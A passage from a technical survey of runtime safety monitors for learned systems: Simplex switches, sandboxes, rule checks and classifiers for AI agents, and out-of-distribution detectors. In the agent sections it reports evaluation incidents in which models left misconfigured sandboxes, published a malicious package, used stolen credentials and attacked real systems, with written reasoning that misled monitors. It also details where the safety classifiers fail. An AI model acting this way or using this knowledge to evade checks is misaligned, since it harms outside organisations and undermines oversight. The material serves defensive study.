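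The system also relies on GPS and the terrain database, as AFRL notes. After a Taiwanese F-16 without the system crashed into the sea in January 2026, a former instructor pilot warned against assuming that the system would have saved the aircraft. He told NOWnews, in *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), that it cannot act if the mission computer that supplies its data has failed.

### Taxiing with a badly trained network

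The ASTM standard F3269-17 applies the same idea to drones with functions too complex to verify in the usual way. It describes how to surround such a function with monitors and a safe alternative. According to *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020), the aim is for the US aviation regulator to accept the surrounding architecture as sufficient, so that developers can change the complex function without certifying the whole aircraft again.

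Cofer's team at the aerospace company Collins built a demonstration based on this standard, in which a neural network steers a taxiing aircraft. The network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline using camera images, while separate monitors estimate it by conventional means. The preferred monitor adds up GPS velocities over time. A second finds the painted line with edge detection and takes over if GPS fails or becomes less accurate. If neither is available, a third calculates the position from measured accelerations, starting from the last good estimate.

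The decision module has three commands: normal, slow and halt. It predicts where the aircraft would come to rest and how uncertain that prediction is. Slowing down helps because halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter. It also allows time for the network's estimate to improve and the monitors' uncertainty to fall. Another monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the training data, which helps the system decide when to resume after slowing or stopping.

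To provoke errors, the team trained one network only on morning images and ran it at 4 p.m. They trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In the runs Cofer presents, the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. He gives no failure rates, so the demonstration shows that the architecture can work but not how reliably. He also questions whether engineers can always build monitors and a fallback that are easier to verify than the learned component. A painted line on a taxiway is a favourable case because simple instruments can check the network's answer.

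### Where the guarantee breaks down

The Simplex guarantee depends on a correct model of the machine's motion. Suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s². If the switch acts when the car is 46.5 metres from the obstacle and travelling at 20 m/s, the car hits the obstacle at about 10.4 m/s (37 km/h). Engineers could design for the wet road and switch at 63.7 metres, but on a dry road the fallback would then take over about 17 metres earlier than necessary.

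The decision module also needs an accurate measurement of the machine's state. If the car measures its speed as 20 m/s but is travelling at 22, it needs 51.3 metres to stop instead of 43.3. If the perception software misses the obstacle, the module has no distance to check.

The fallback also has to work. A safety proof that relies on braking doesn't hold if the brakes fail, and a stopped car is not necessarily in a safe state.

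Caution has drawbacks even when all the assumptions hold. *SOTER on ROS* (2020), which describes Simplex software for robots, tests a simulated drone whose decision module checks the next few points of its planned path. When the module checks further ahead, the drone keeps further from the walls. In another test, two robots have separate fallbacks for collisions, leaving the permitted area and low batteries. More than one fallback may need to act at once, so the programmers ranked them, with collisions first and batteries last. A proof for each fallback on its own does not cover conflicts between them, such as when a robot waits for another to pass and may run out of charge.

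### Working without a verified fallback or perfect perception

Mehmood and colleagues remove the need to verify the fallback in advance. At each step, an unverified planner extends the learned controller's next command into a complete plan, such as steering to the roadside and stopping. The decision module simulates the plan. If the plan stays safe indefinitely, the module stores it and carries out the first command. If the plan fails or the check takes too long, the module continues with the last plan that passed. The machine therefore always has a checked plan available, provided it starts with one.

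The tests used simulated F-16s flying towards one another across a circle, with neural networks that advise pairs of aircraft how to avoid each other. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two come within 175 feet, well inside the 500 feet that counts as a near collision. With the stored plans and a required distance of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. With four aircraft, the networks alone kept them 5,342 feet apart, while the new method let them pass at 1,600 feet and so interfered less with their intended routes.

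In the simulation with 15 aircraft, the closest approach was 1,500.5 feet, only six inches above the minimum. A gust of wind could push real aircraft closer than that. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also tested plans against uncertainty in a simulation of seven ground robots. The decision module calculated all the positions each robot might reach, which took about two milliseconds on a laptop. This method still requires a sound model and realistic limits on the disturbances.

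A monitor can check for signs that the environment model used in a safety proof is wrong. Könighofer and colleagues describe a method by Fulton and Platzer that restricts a learner to actions permitted by a verified strategy, as long as the environment behaves as the proof assumed. If the environment behaves differently, the learner may try other actions, including unsafe ones. The original guarantee then no longer applies, and the method can only make unsafe behaviour less likely by guiding the learner back towards situations the model covers.

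Recent work on driving focuses on errors in perception and prediction. In SODA-MPC, a 2025 method by Contreras and colleagues, the car switches to a more conservative controller when the uncertainty of an ensemble of models exceeds a limit calibrated on data. *AutoAgent0* (2026) adds a checking layer to existing driving networks without retraining them. A separate detector compares camera and lidar data to find objects that the driving network may have missed. Fixed rules then score each proposed path for collisions, time to collision, lane keeping and progress. If no path passes, a vision-language model chooses a manoeuvre such as braking, passing the obstacle or reversing. The system uses ordinary geometry to turn that choice into a path, then checks the path against the same rules before the car moves.

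In simulated tests on rare situations, adding the layer improved the results of all three driving networks. Collisions with pedestrians and animals almost disappeared. In some of the cases where a collision was avoided, the car stopped because the system found no acceptable way to continue. In a second set of tests, the layer made the ride less comfortable.

*AutoAgent0* handles perception errors that a classical Simplex switch would not detect, but it lacks the classical guarantee. Its detector includes learned parts that can also miss objects, and a path that passes the rules covers only the next stretch of driving. Mehmood and colleagues' decision module would reject such a path unless it could also verify that the car would remain safe after the path ended.

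## Limiting and checking what software agents do

A software agent consists of a language model, a program that runs it, and whatever that program can access. The model only produces text. When the text contains a tool call, which is a structured request to do something such as read a file or send an email, the program carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then produces the next call. The Australian Signals Directorate, in guidance written with agencies from four other countries, also counts memory, planning workflows and external data sources among an agent's parts. Most of the harm an agent can do comes through its tools, accounts and network connections.

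A safety filter for a car can calculate how much room the car needs to stop, but nobody can calculate a comparable margin for a bank transfer, because the same request may settle a genuine invoice or pay a fraudster. Software agents also often have no equivalent of braking. For example, nobody can recall a sent email. Telling the model what not to do helps, but Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues point out in *Assured Autonomy* (2025) that prompts are not enforceable constraints. Operators therefore limit what the agent can reach and check what it tries to do.

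### Isolation, network and identity

Suppose a company uses an agent to review supplier invoices. The agent compares each invoice with the purchase order and adds a comment, and employees release the payments.

The outermost layer is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that restricts which files, programs and machines the agent can use. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on agents on 20 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. It recommends that agents always work in a sandbox, as Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. For particularly high-risk work, the agency prefers an environment with no outside connection, where people have installed the tools and data beforehand. A sandbox without flaws enforces its restrictions whatever the model writes.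 But it doesn't prevent harmful actions within those restrictions, so if the invoice database is in the sandbox, the agent can corrupt every record.

A network allowlist lets the agent contact only approved addresses. It checks where a message is going but not whether the content should be sent there. The invoice agent may need the company's mail server, for example, and could use it to send the supplier list to anyone. The NCSC suggests adding a proxy, an intermediate server that can interpret the type of request being made and hold unusual requests for a person to approve.

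The agent should also have its own account, with only the permissions its task requires and credentials that expire as soon as practical. A proxy can insert the credentials into requests so that the agent never holds them. The account system checks which account is making a request and what that account may do, but not the reason for the request. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in its workflow and uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted account took every action. This attack could not make the invoice agent release a payment if its account lacked permission to do so.

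Fixed permissions tend to be too broad for any single task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tests classifiers that decide which permissions each task needs and withhold the rest. RoBERTa-large, a small language model trained for this purpose, withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks. Claude Haiku, a larger model given only a few examples, did so in 11%. But RoBERTa granted fewer unnecessary permissions, and it could match or beat Haiku on both risk and availability if the system had to handle no more than 84% of tasks automatically. Permission to read databases made up 34% of the unnecessary permissions RoBERTa still granted, weighted by severity.

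### A rule check on each tool call

Account permissions are often too coarse to enforce the limits a company may want, such as letting an agent edit only some fields of a record or make transfers only below a certain amount. A rule check can enforce such limits by examining each tool call before the program carries it out. In *AgentSpec* (2025), a language for writing these rules, each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. The trigger might be a financial transaction, the condition an amount above a threshold, and the response a request for the user's confirmation. *Agentao* (2026), a program for running agents, allows each call, denies it, or asks a person to decide. It applies its strictest prohibitions before the ordinary rules, so a broad permission can't override them.

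A first attempt at a rule for the invoice agent might deny every call to the payment tool and allow every call that reads or edits an invoice record. Suppose the company's payment system automatically pays all approved invoices each night.

| Tool call | Verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read invoice 4471 | Allow | The agent sees the invoice |
| Release payment for invoice 4471 | Deny | No money moves |
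| Set the status of invoice 4471 to "approved" | Allow | The company pays the invoice that night |

The third call breaks the company's policy without touching the payment tool. The check applied the rule correctly, but the rule was wrong. *ToolGuardian* (2026), another rule system, warns that a deterministic check always gives the same answer to the same call, but that answer will be wrong if the rule is wrong or lacks a needed exception. A better rule would allow calls that read records or edit the comment field, deny payment calls, and send all other calls to a person. It would stop the approval, but someone would also have to confirm the correction of a mistyped due date.

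Some rules depend on what has already happened. For example, a company might let an agent approve an invoice once a manager has agreed, but the model might produce a false statement that the manager agreed. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into rule checks, guards against this by taking facts only from tool results and the user's messages, not from the model's output. Its checks take microseconds and need no further call to a language model. The policy still has to specify which tool results count as proof, because an invoice is also a tool result, and the supplier who wrote it could have included a false statement that the manager agreed.

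Several calls that are harmless on their own can also cause harm together. The invoice agent may read a supplier's bank details and may send emails, but it should not email the bank details to a stranger. *Sapien* (2026) checks each call against the whole sequence so far and can carry values from one step to the next, so a rule could require the agent to read an invoice's purchase order before commenting on that invoice. FORGE, the system in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), traces the events that each action depends on, even across several agents, so it would still trace the bank details to their source if the invoice agent passed them to a second agent to email.

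Many written prohibitions cannot be turned into simple rules. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security instructions that developers had written for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A classifier labelled 16.6% of them as enforceable through the product's built-in permission settings. When people checked a sample, only 35% of these matches were correct, although the classifier had missed none, which puts the real share at about 6%. For example, an instruction never to commit secrets depends on what a file contains, which permission patterns cannot check. Languages such as *Sapien*'s can express more, partly by passing some conditions to a language model, but this is less certain than applying a fixed rule.

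Rule checks can make an agent more useful as well as safer. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that blocking forbidden calls raised the share of tasks completed on a benchmark that scores the final state of the data. If an airline's agent changes a ticket against the rules, later steps may be unable to repair the booking. Refusing the call leaves the booking intact, so the agent can try something else.

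### Classifiers on what an agent reads and does

Classifiers can judge cases that no fixed rule covers, but they sometimes make mistakes. An input classifier checks what the agent reads for prompt injection, meaning instructions that someone has planted in a web page or file to hijack the agent. An output classifier checks what the agent is about to do. Claude Code's auto mode uses both instead of asking the user to approve each command.

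Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a design in which fixed rules first allow low-risk actions, such as reading files or editing them inside the project. A language model, acting as the output classifier, reviews most other actions, including commands to the operating system. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its calls. Hiding the explanations prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to make a bad decision, and hiding the results keeps instructions planted in them from reaching it. But if the agent tries to cancel a job called abc123, for example, the classifier can't tell whether the agent got that name from a query or made it up.

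The classifier works in two stages. A fast first stage answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags a call, a second stage reasons about the same material in writing before it decides. Anthropic measured the following error rates:

| Test set | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls: harmless ones blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went too far: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
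| 1,000 synthetic data leaks: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. The 17% is about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's words as permission for the action. For instance, a request to clean up a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. A false alarm usually does little harm, because the agent receives the reason for the refusal and can try another way. After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, the program hands the decision to a person, or ends the session if nobody is there.

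The only extra computation Anthropic mentions is a small number of tokens, the units of text a language model processes, for each call. The two-stage design limits the computation because only about one call in twelve needs the slower reasoning.

People who approve commands one by one often let dangerous ones through. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary approval requests. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier stopped 937 (89%). Testers stopped only six that the classifier missed, so adding human approval would have cut the number that got through from 116 to 110. The testers may have been less careful because they were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, but users of the real product also approve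 97% of requests.

A safeguard against prompt injection is useful to the extent that it reduces successful attacks. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times against each model. With auto mode on, no attack succeeded against three Claude models. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% without it, so the test shows little about what auto mode adds. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19% of the attacks succeeded with full access and 5.8% under OpenAI's own automatic review, so the review stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

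BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test in which auto mode did much worse. The test's 128 scenarios covered routine jobs, such as restarting a service or deleting old files, and varied how specific the request was and how much damage a mistake could do. The agent took 253 actions. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 dangerous ones and blocked 22 of the 111 harmless ones, giving a residual hazard of 0.45 and an availability cost of 0.09. Some of the misses came from the fixed rules, because 93 actions never reached the classifier, but the classifier still missed 70% of the dangerous actions that did reach it. Another language model labelled which actions were dangerous, with human verification, and the test requests were not a sample of ordinary work. The result still suggests that Anthropic's 17% may not apply to vague requests with serious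 consequences.

A classifier that treats the user's words as permission also depends on the user having the authority to give it. *Ajar* (2026) found that auto mode allowed every call in a test set when the user's own message asked for it. In the invoice example, an employee with no authority over payments might ask the agent to release one. According to Anthropic, an organisation can also set "hard deny" rules in auto mode, which a user's request does not override. Removing the agent account's permission to release payments has the same effect, and less can go wrong.

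### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, trusts sandboxes with fixed limits on file and network access far more than AI-based checks such as auto mode, because those checks can give different answers for the same input. That is a good reason to rely on the sandbox first, but a sandbox protects only if someone has configured it correctly.

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the AI platform Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organisations in six of those runs. In these tests, the model had to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden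 piece of information. The model was told in the prompt that it had no internet access, but it had access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the test environment.

In one run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In four other runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. The earliest incident was in April. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July had not noticed anything.

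The models were intentionally run without their usual classifiers because the tests measure what a model can do when nothing blocks it. The prompts did not limit where the model could search, and nobody monitored the runs as they happened. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it had largely relied on one layer of protection, the configuration of the environment. One attempt to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox before the first run might have exposed the error.

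Anthropic now asks its partners to verify that the sandbox is isolated before every evaluation and to have the model probe it for weaknesses under close supervision. They should also confirm that each exercise has a solution, since a model that can't reach its intended target often looks for another way. Prompts should state a boundary as an instruction, such as "do not access the internet", rather than as a fact about the environment, because the model has no instruction to follow if the fact turns out to be false. Anthropic also added a classifier that blocks attempts to leave the test environment before they take effect.

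In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in a set of records that the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no others of similar severity.

### Reviewing whole sequences and written reasoning

A second language model can review the full record of an agent's work and find patterns that no single call reveals. These reviews often happen afterwards, so they may detect harm without preventing it. The record may also include the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its next action. This reasoning can reveal a plan before the agent acts on it, but it can also mislead the reviewer.

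Anthropic tested this in September 2026 by running its monitors on the records of the three incidents from July. For the PyPI attack, the reviewing model flagged about 1% of the actions. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the reviewer accepted this. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the messages, tool calls and results, the reviewer flagged about 50%. Auto mode's classifier, which never sees the reasoning, would have blocked 66%.

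In the incident with an unreleased research model, by contrast, the reviewer probably caught the harm only because the model had noticed it and written about it in its reasoning. The tool calls and their results raised no alarm, and auto mode would have blocked only 7% of the actions. Based on these results, two separate reviews, one with the reasoning and one without, would have flagged all three incidents, but with roughly twice the computation and more false alarms.

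The written reasoning had also misled Anthropic's own staff. In July, the company concluded that its models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the exercise. In September, it withdrew that explanation for Mythos 5, whose reasoning it now considers biased towards continuing the task. Anthropic had edited the evidence in the record and re-run the model from points within it. Edits that made a simulation less plausible hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence of a real internet connection was unambiguous.

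OpenAI has reported a related problem with GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release in September 2026. According to The Stack, the model card describes a "substantial decrease" from earlier models in how well monitors can work from the model's written reasoning. OpenAI's safety overview says that models of this class could evade such monitors under adversarial conditions. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. In OpenAI's broader evaluations, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. OpenAI still concludes that developers need ways to audit models that go beyond reading their reasoning. In 2025, several of its researchers co-wrote a paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo.

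Reviewers can still raise an alarm based on an agent's written reasoning, as in the case of the research model, but they should not use that reasoning to clear an action that looks dangerous from the tool calls alone.

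## Detecting inputs and predictions a model cannot handle

Safety filters and fallback controllers usually can't protect a pedestrian whom the perception model has missed. A monitor on the model can catch the error earlier. It examines the model's input, intermediate values or output, and flags the prediction as unreliable.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Many monitors look for out-of-distribution inputs, on the assumption that a model does well on data like its training data and badly on anything else. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that engineers should instead judge a monitor by whether it catches the model's errors. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs it answers correctly. All other inputs are out-of-model-scope, and the scope changes when developers retrain the model.

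One of their examples is a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, such as cats, trucks and ships. It classifies 93.7% of ordinary test pictures correctly, 80.4% when they are brightened by a factor of two, and 37.9% at a factor of four. The pictures don't stop resembling the training data at any obvious factor. A monitor that rejected every picture brightened by a factor of two would discard about four correct answers for every error it caught. One that accepted every ordinary picture would let through the 6.3% that the network gets wrong.

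Guérin and colleagues also measured how much a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would help. They could simulate one because they had assembled the test data and knew which pictures were unfamiliar. In the most favourable tests, the unfamiliar pictures showed things for which the network had no class, so it classified all of them wrongly. The detector still usually missed more than 7% of the network's errors. It did worse on altered pictures, such as blurred ones.

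These tests contained a large share of unfamiliar pictures, which makes the detector look more useful than it would be where such pictures are rare. If one input in a hundred is novel, and a model errs on all of those and on 6% of familiar inputs, a perfect novelty detector would catch only about one error in seven.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses traffic signs to show that errors on familiar and unfamiliar inputs have different causes. For a car developed for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside the operating envelope, while a rare European sign is inside it but may have appeared in too few training images for the model to learn it. The model may also have failed to learn other signs because developers tuned the training for the best overall score. A detector of unfamiliar inputs could catch the Chinese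 sign and perhaps the rare one, but it is not designed to reject signs that look like the training data, even if the model misreads them.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses "out-of-model-scope" differently. An input is out of scope if the network's internal values lack the features its predictions have been shown to rely on. An input can therefore be out of scope even if the network happens to predict correctly. This definition is useful because a monitor can check for the features during use, when nobody knows the right answer.

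### Scores from the input and the output

Most monitors reduce each input to one or a few numbers and raise an alarm when a number passes a threshold. The simplest monitors use image statistics. Dario and colleagues compute four for each image: brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. They fit a curve to each statistic's distribution over the training images and reject a new image if any of its four values falls in an extreme tail, such as the outermost 1%. This check needs only the training images and can run before the model does. But the statistics don't measure what an image shows, so a picture of a car park can pass as easily as one of a runway.

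Other monitors use the model's output. For each class, a classifier's last layer produces a raw score z, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^zᵢ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂ + … + e^z_K)

The maximum softmax probability is the largest of these K values, and the monitor rejects the input if it is too low. The energy score uses the same logits but takes the logarithm of the sum:

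E = log(e^z₁ + e^z₂ + … + e^z_K)

Here too, a low value leads to rejection. Some publications put a minus sign in front of the score, so a high value leads to rejection instead. Both scores require only some held-out data to set the threshold.

Take a model with three classes and two images:

| | Pedestrian logit | Cyclist logit | Car logit | Maximum probability | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
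| Image A | 8 | 2 | 1 | 0.997 | 8.0 |
| Image B | 2 | −4 | −5 | 0.997 | 2.0 |

For image A, the exponentials are about 2,981, 7.4 and 2.7, and their sum is 2,991. The maximum probability is 2,981/2,991, or 0.997, and the energy score is log 2,991, or 8.0. Every logit of image B is 6 lower, which divides all three exponentials by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same but the energy score falls to 2.0. If familiar images usually score above 5, an energy monitor rejects image B, while a softmax monitor gives both images the same score.

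Both scores typically fail through overconfidence, as when the digit classifier was almost certain about thousands of pictures of clothing. Dividing all logits by a constant T before applying softmax reduces this problem. With T = 3 and a threshold of 0.6, Cheng and colleagues filtered out much of the clothing while keeping the classifier's performance on digits. In the example above, though, T = 3 lowers the maximum probability of both images to 0.81. The energy score has its own weakness, because an unfamiliar or misread input can also produce large logits.

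### Scores from the network's internal values

Each layer of a network turns an input into a list of numbers called activations. A monitor can record the activations that training data produce and check whether a new input's activations fit the pattern.

An activation's z-score is how many standard deviations it is above or below its training average. A monitor might reject any input with a z-score above 3 or below −3, but checking each activation separately ignores how activations vary together. Suppose two activations normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. An input with z-scores of 2 and 2 is ordinary, but one with 2 and −2 is very strange, even though each value is acceptable on its own.

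The Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account. For a list of activations v, with training average μ and covariance matrix Σ, it is

D = √((v − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ)).

In the example, D² = (z₁² − 1.8z₁z₂ + z₂²)/0.19. The ordinary input has a distance of 2.1, and the strange one has a distance of 8.9.

The method needs enough training data to estimate the covariances, and 500 activations already have more than 125,000 of them. It also suits activations that form a single bell-shaped cloud, but a model's activations may not. Cheng and colleagues warn against assuming this shape. In a bell curve, only 0.3% of values lie more than three standard deviations from the average, but in other distributions the share can be as high as 11%.

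Nearest-neighbour distance assumes no particular shape for the distribution of training activations. The monitor stores the activations of the training examples and scores a new input by its distance to the k-th closest one, for example the 10th. This takes more memory and search time. It also tends to raise false alarms for rare but legitimate inputs, because they have few close neighbours. Neither distance catches an error on an input whose activations lie in a dense region of training examples.

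Box abstraction takes less computation to run. For each activation i, the developer records the smallest and largest values in the training data, mᵢ and Mᵢ, and chooses a small margin δ. The monitor raises an alarm if any activation of a new input falls outside the range from mᵢ − δ to Mᵢ + δ. Together these ranges form a box, which may include large regions without training data. The strange input above would pass if each activation had reached 2 and −2 somewhere in the training data. Grouping similar training examples and building a separate box for each group removes some of this empty space.

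A few odd training examples can stretch a box considerably. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that training data usually include inputs the model gets wrong. One of Guérin and colleagues' networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training pictures. When they built their boxes only from correctly classified pictures, the average share of errors caught rose from 75% to 77%, and the share of alarms that were correct barely changed.

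Cheng and colleagues describe how engineers can also use a box to prove that no activations inside it lead the remaining layers to an unsafe output. This avoids analysing every possible image. The proof covers only inputs whose activations stay inside the box, so the monitor checks during use that they do.

### Ensembles and conformal prediction

An ensemble consists of several models trained separately for the same task, and disagreement between them suggests that the answer is uncertain. If M models give a class the probabilities p₁ to p_M, the monitor can use their average p̄ and their variance, ((p₁ − p̄)² + … + (p_M − p̄)²)/M. If five models in a vehicle put the probability of a pedestrian at 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, the average is 0.58 and the standard deviation is 0.35, which is a good reason for the vehicle to slow down.

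An ensemble needs no examples of unfamiliar inputs, but it multiplies the computation required to train and run the model. Monte Carlo dropout, a variant that takes less computation, runs one network several times with different parts switched off at random. Models trained on the same data can also make the same mistake. If none of them has a class for dogs, for example, they may all confidently give a dog the same wrong label.

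Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers C(x) with a guaranteed chance of including the right one:

P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − δ

The developer needs labelled calibration data that the model did not train on. Suppose there are 99 calibration images and δ is 0.1. For each image, the developer computes 1 minus the probability that the model gave the correct class. The 90th smallest result is the cut-off, because 90 is 0.9 × (99 + 1). If the cut-off is 0.7, the set for a new image contains every class with a probability of at least 0.3. A monitor can accept the prediction if the set contains one class and reject it if the set contains several or none.

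The guarantee requires the calibration data and the new input to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Consecutive video frames break this assumption, as does a change in the weather. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over all inputs. If 10% of a car's driving is at night, the sets could include the right answer 95% of the time by day but only 45% of the time at night and still average 90% overall.

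Adaptive conformal prediction drops the exchangeability assumption by adjusting the level after each prediction:

δ_(t+1) = δ_t + γ(δ − e_t)

Here e_t is 1 if the last set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise. With δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, each miss lowers the level by 0.0045, which makes the following sets wider, and each success raises it by 0.0005. Over a long run, the share of misses approaches 10% for any sequence of data. But the theorem guarantees only that the share is within 181/T of the target after T predictions. At ten predictions a second, this guarantee takes three minutes to tighten to ten percentage points. The misses may also cluster. The method also requires feedback soon after each prediction on whether it was right, which is possible for the future position of a car but not for a pedestrian whom no sensor detected.

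### Consistency over time

Some monitors check a network's outputs against one another, without using its internal values. A typical rule is that an object detected in frames t − 1 and t + 1 must also appear in frame t, with the same label. Cheng and colleagues describe another approach, which divides the image into regions and records which sizes and positions of objects occur in each region of the training images. The monitor raises an alarm if a detected object matches no record.

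People can write the temporal rules without training data. However, a rule that needs the next frame adds a delay, and at ten frames a second, a car travelling at 20 m/s covers two metres between frames. The rules also catch only errors that change between frames, so they don't flag a detector that overlooks a wheelchair user in every frame.

### Measuring what a monitor gains and costs

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) introduced three measures for evaluating a monitor. Safety gain is the hazard that the monitor removes, residual hazard is the errors that it lets through, and availability cost is the correct answers that it rejects. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the model without a monitor.

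In their general form, these measures depend on all the consequences of a prediction, so overlooking a pedestrian on the pavement can count for less than overlooking one in the road. Safety gain can be negative, for instance if false alarms make a car brake hard in fast traffic.

Evaluators can rarely calculate all the consequences, so they simplify. Dario and colleagues treat every image as equally important, so each measure becomes a share of all images. Safety gain is the share on which the model is wrong and the monitor rejects.

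### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues used these measures to compare three monitors for their runway detector. The detector is YOLOv5-n, a small, fast network that they trained further on 6,410 images of 22 runways. They counted a predicted box as correct only if its overlap with the true box was at least 70% of the area the two boxes cover together, which is stricter than the usual 50%. They counted an image as an error if any box was missing or wrong.

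The envelope monitor checked whether the aircraft was inside the landing cone. A second monitor checked the four image statistics. The third applied box abstraction to the last layer before the output, using only the activations of correct detections. The table gives the results on the 2,212 test images, and its last column is derived from the other figures.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate on accepted images |
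|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Envelope | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 19.6% |
| Image statistics | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.9% |
| Box abstraction | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 18.1% |
| Envelope + statistics | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 19.5% |
| Envelope + box | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 17.6% |
| Statistics + box | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 18.0% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 17.7% |

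Dario and colleagues emphasise that the gains of the three monitors nearly add up, which suggests that they catch different errors.

Together, the three monitors roughly halved the residual hazard, but mostly because they rejected 40.8% of the images. Rejecting that many at random would have cut the residual hazard to about 12%. Accepted predictions were wrong 17.7% of the time, only a little less often than without any monitor.

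The detector was wrong on about 38% of the images the box monitor rejected, compared with 22% for the envelope monitor and 21% for the image statistics, which is close to the detector's overall error rate. Adding the image statistics to the other two monitors led to the rejection of another 10.8% of all images without making the accepted predictions more reliable.

The image monitor also rejected about 18% of the images inside the landing cone. With thresholds of around 1%, it should have rejected only a few per cent if the test images looked like the training images. Perhaps 22 runways were too few to show how much airports vary. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors would make a system unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

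### Corrupted images

Detectors of unfamiliar inputs should do better when the inputs really are unusual. Dario and colleagues therefore applied five kinds of corruption to the test images, each at three strengths, and ran the image-statistics and box monitors on the results. Four of the fifteen cases show the range:

| Corruption | Model wrong | Caught by image statistics | Availability cost of image statistics | Caught by box monitor |
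|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Gaussian noise | 0.816 | 0.816 | 0.184 | 0.047 |
| Medium defocus blur | 0.421 | 0.421 | 0.579 | 0.094 |
| Strong fog | 0.293 | 0.281 | 0.666 | 0.080 |
| Medium frosted blur | 0.386 | 0.060 | 0.134 | 0.062 |

Under strong noise, the image monitor caught every error by rejecting every image. That is a sensible response when the detector is wrong more than four times out of five, and the aircraft should stop relying on that camera. The box monitor caught only 6% of the same errors. Dario and colleagues attribute its weak results on corrupted images to its dependence on the network's own activations, which the corruption also disturbs.

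In strong fog, the detector was right on 71% of the images, but the image monitor rejected 95% of them. The monitor detects unfamiliar inputs rather than errors, so it rejected many images that the detector handled correctly. An operator who wanted to fly in fog would need a different monitor or foggy images in the training data. The rejections are less of a problem in this experiment because its envelope excludes fog.

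Medium frosted blur nearly doubled the detector's error rate, to 0.386, but the image monitor rejected only 19.4% of the blurred images, compared with 19.1% of the clean ones. This is probably because frosted blur mostly shuffles neighbouring pixels, which leaves brightness and colour almost unchanged. The monitor's safety gain, the part of the error rate it caught, was 0.060. Adding the box monitor raised this to only 0.112, so more than 70% of the errors still got through.

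### Predicting a violation of a safety property

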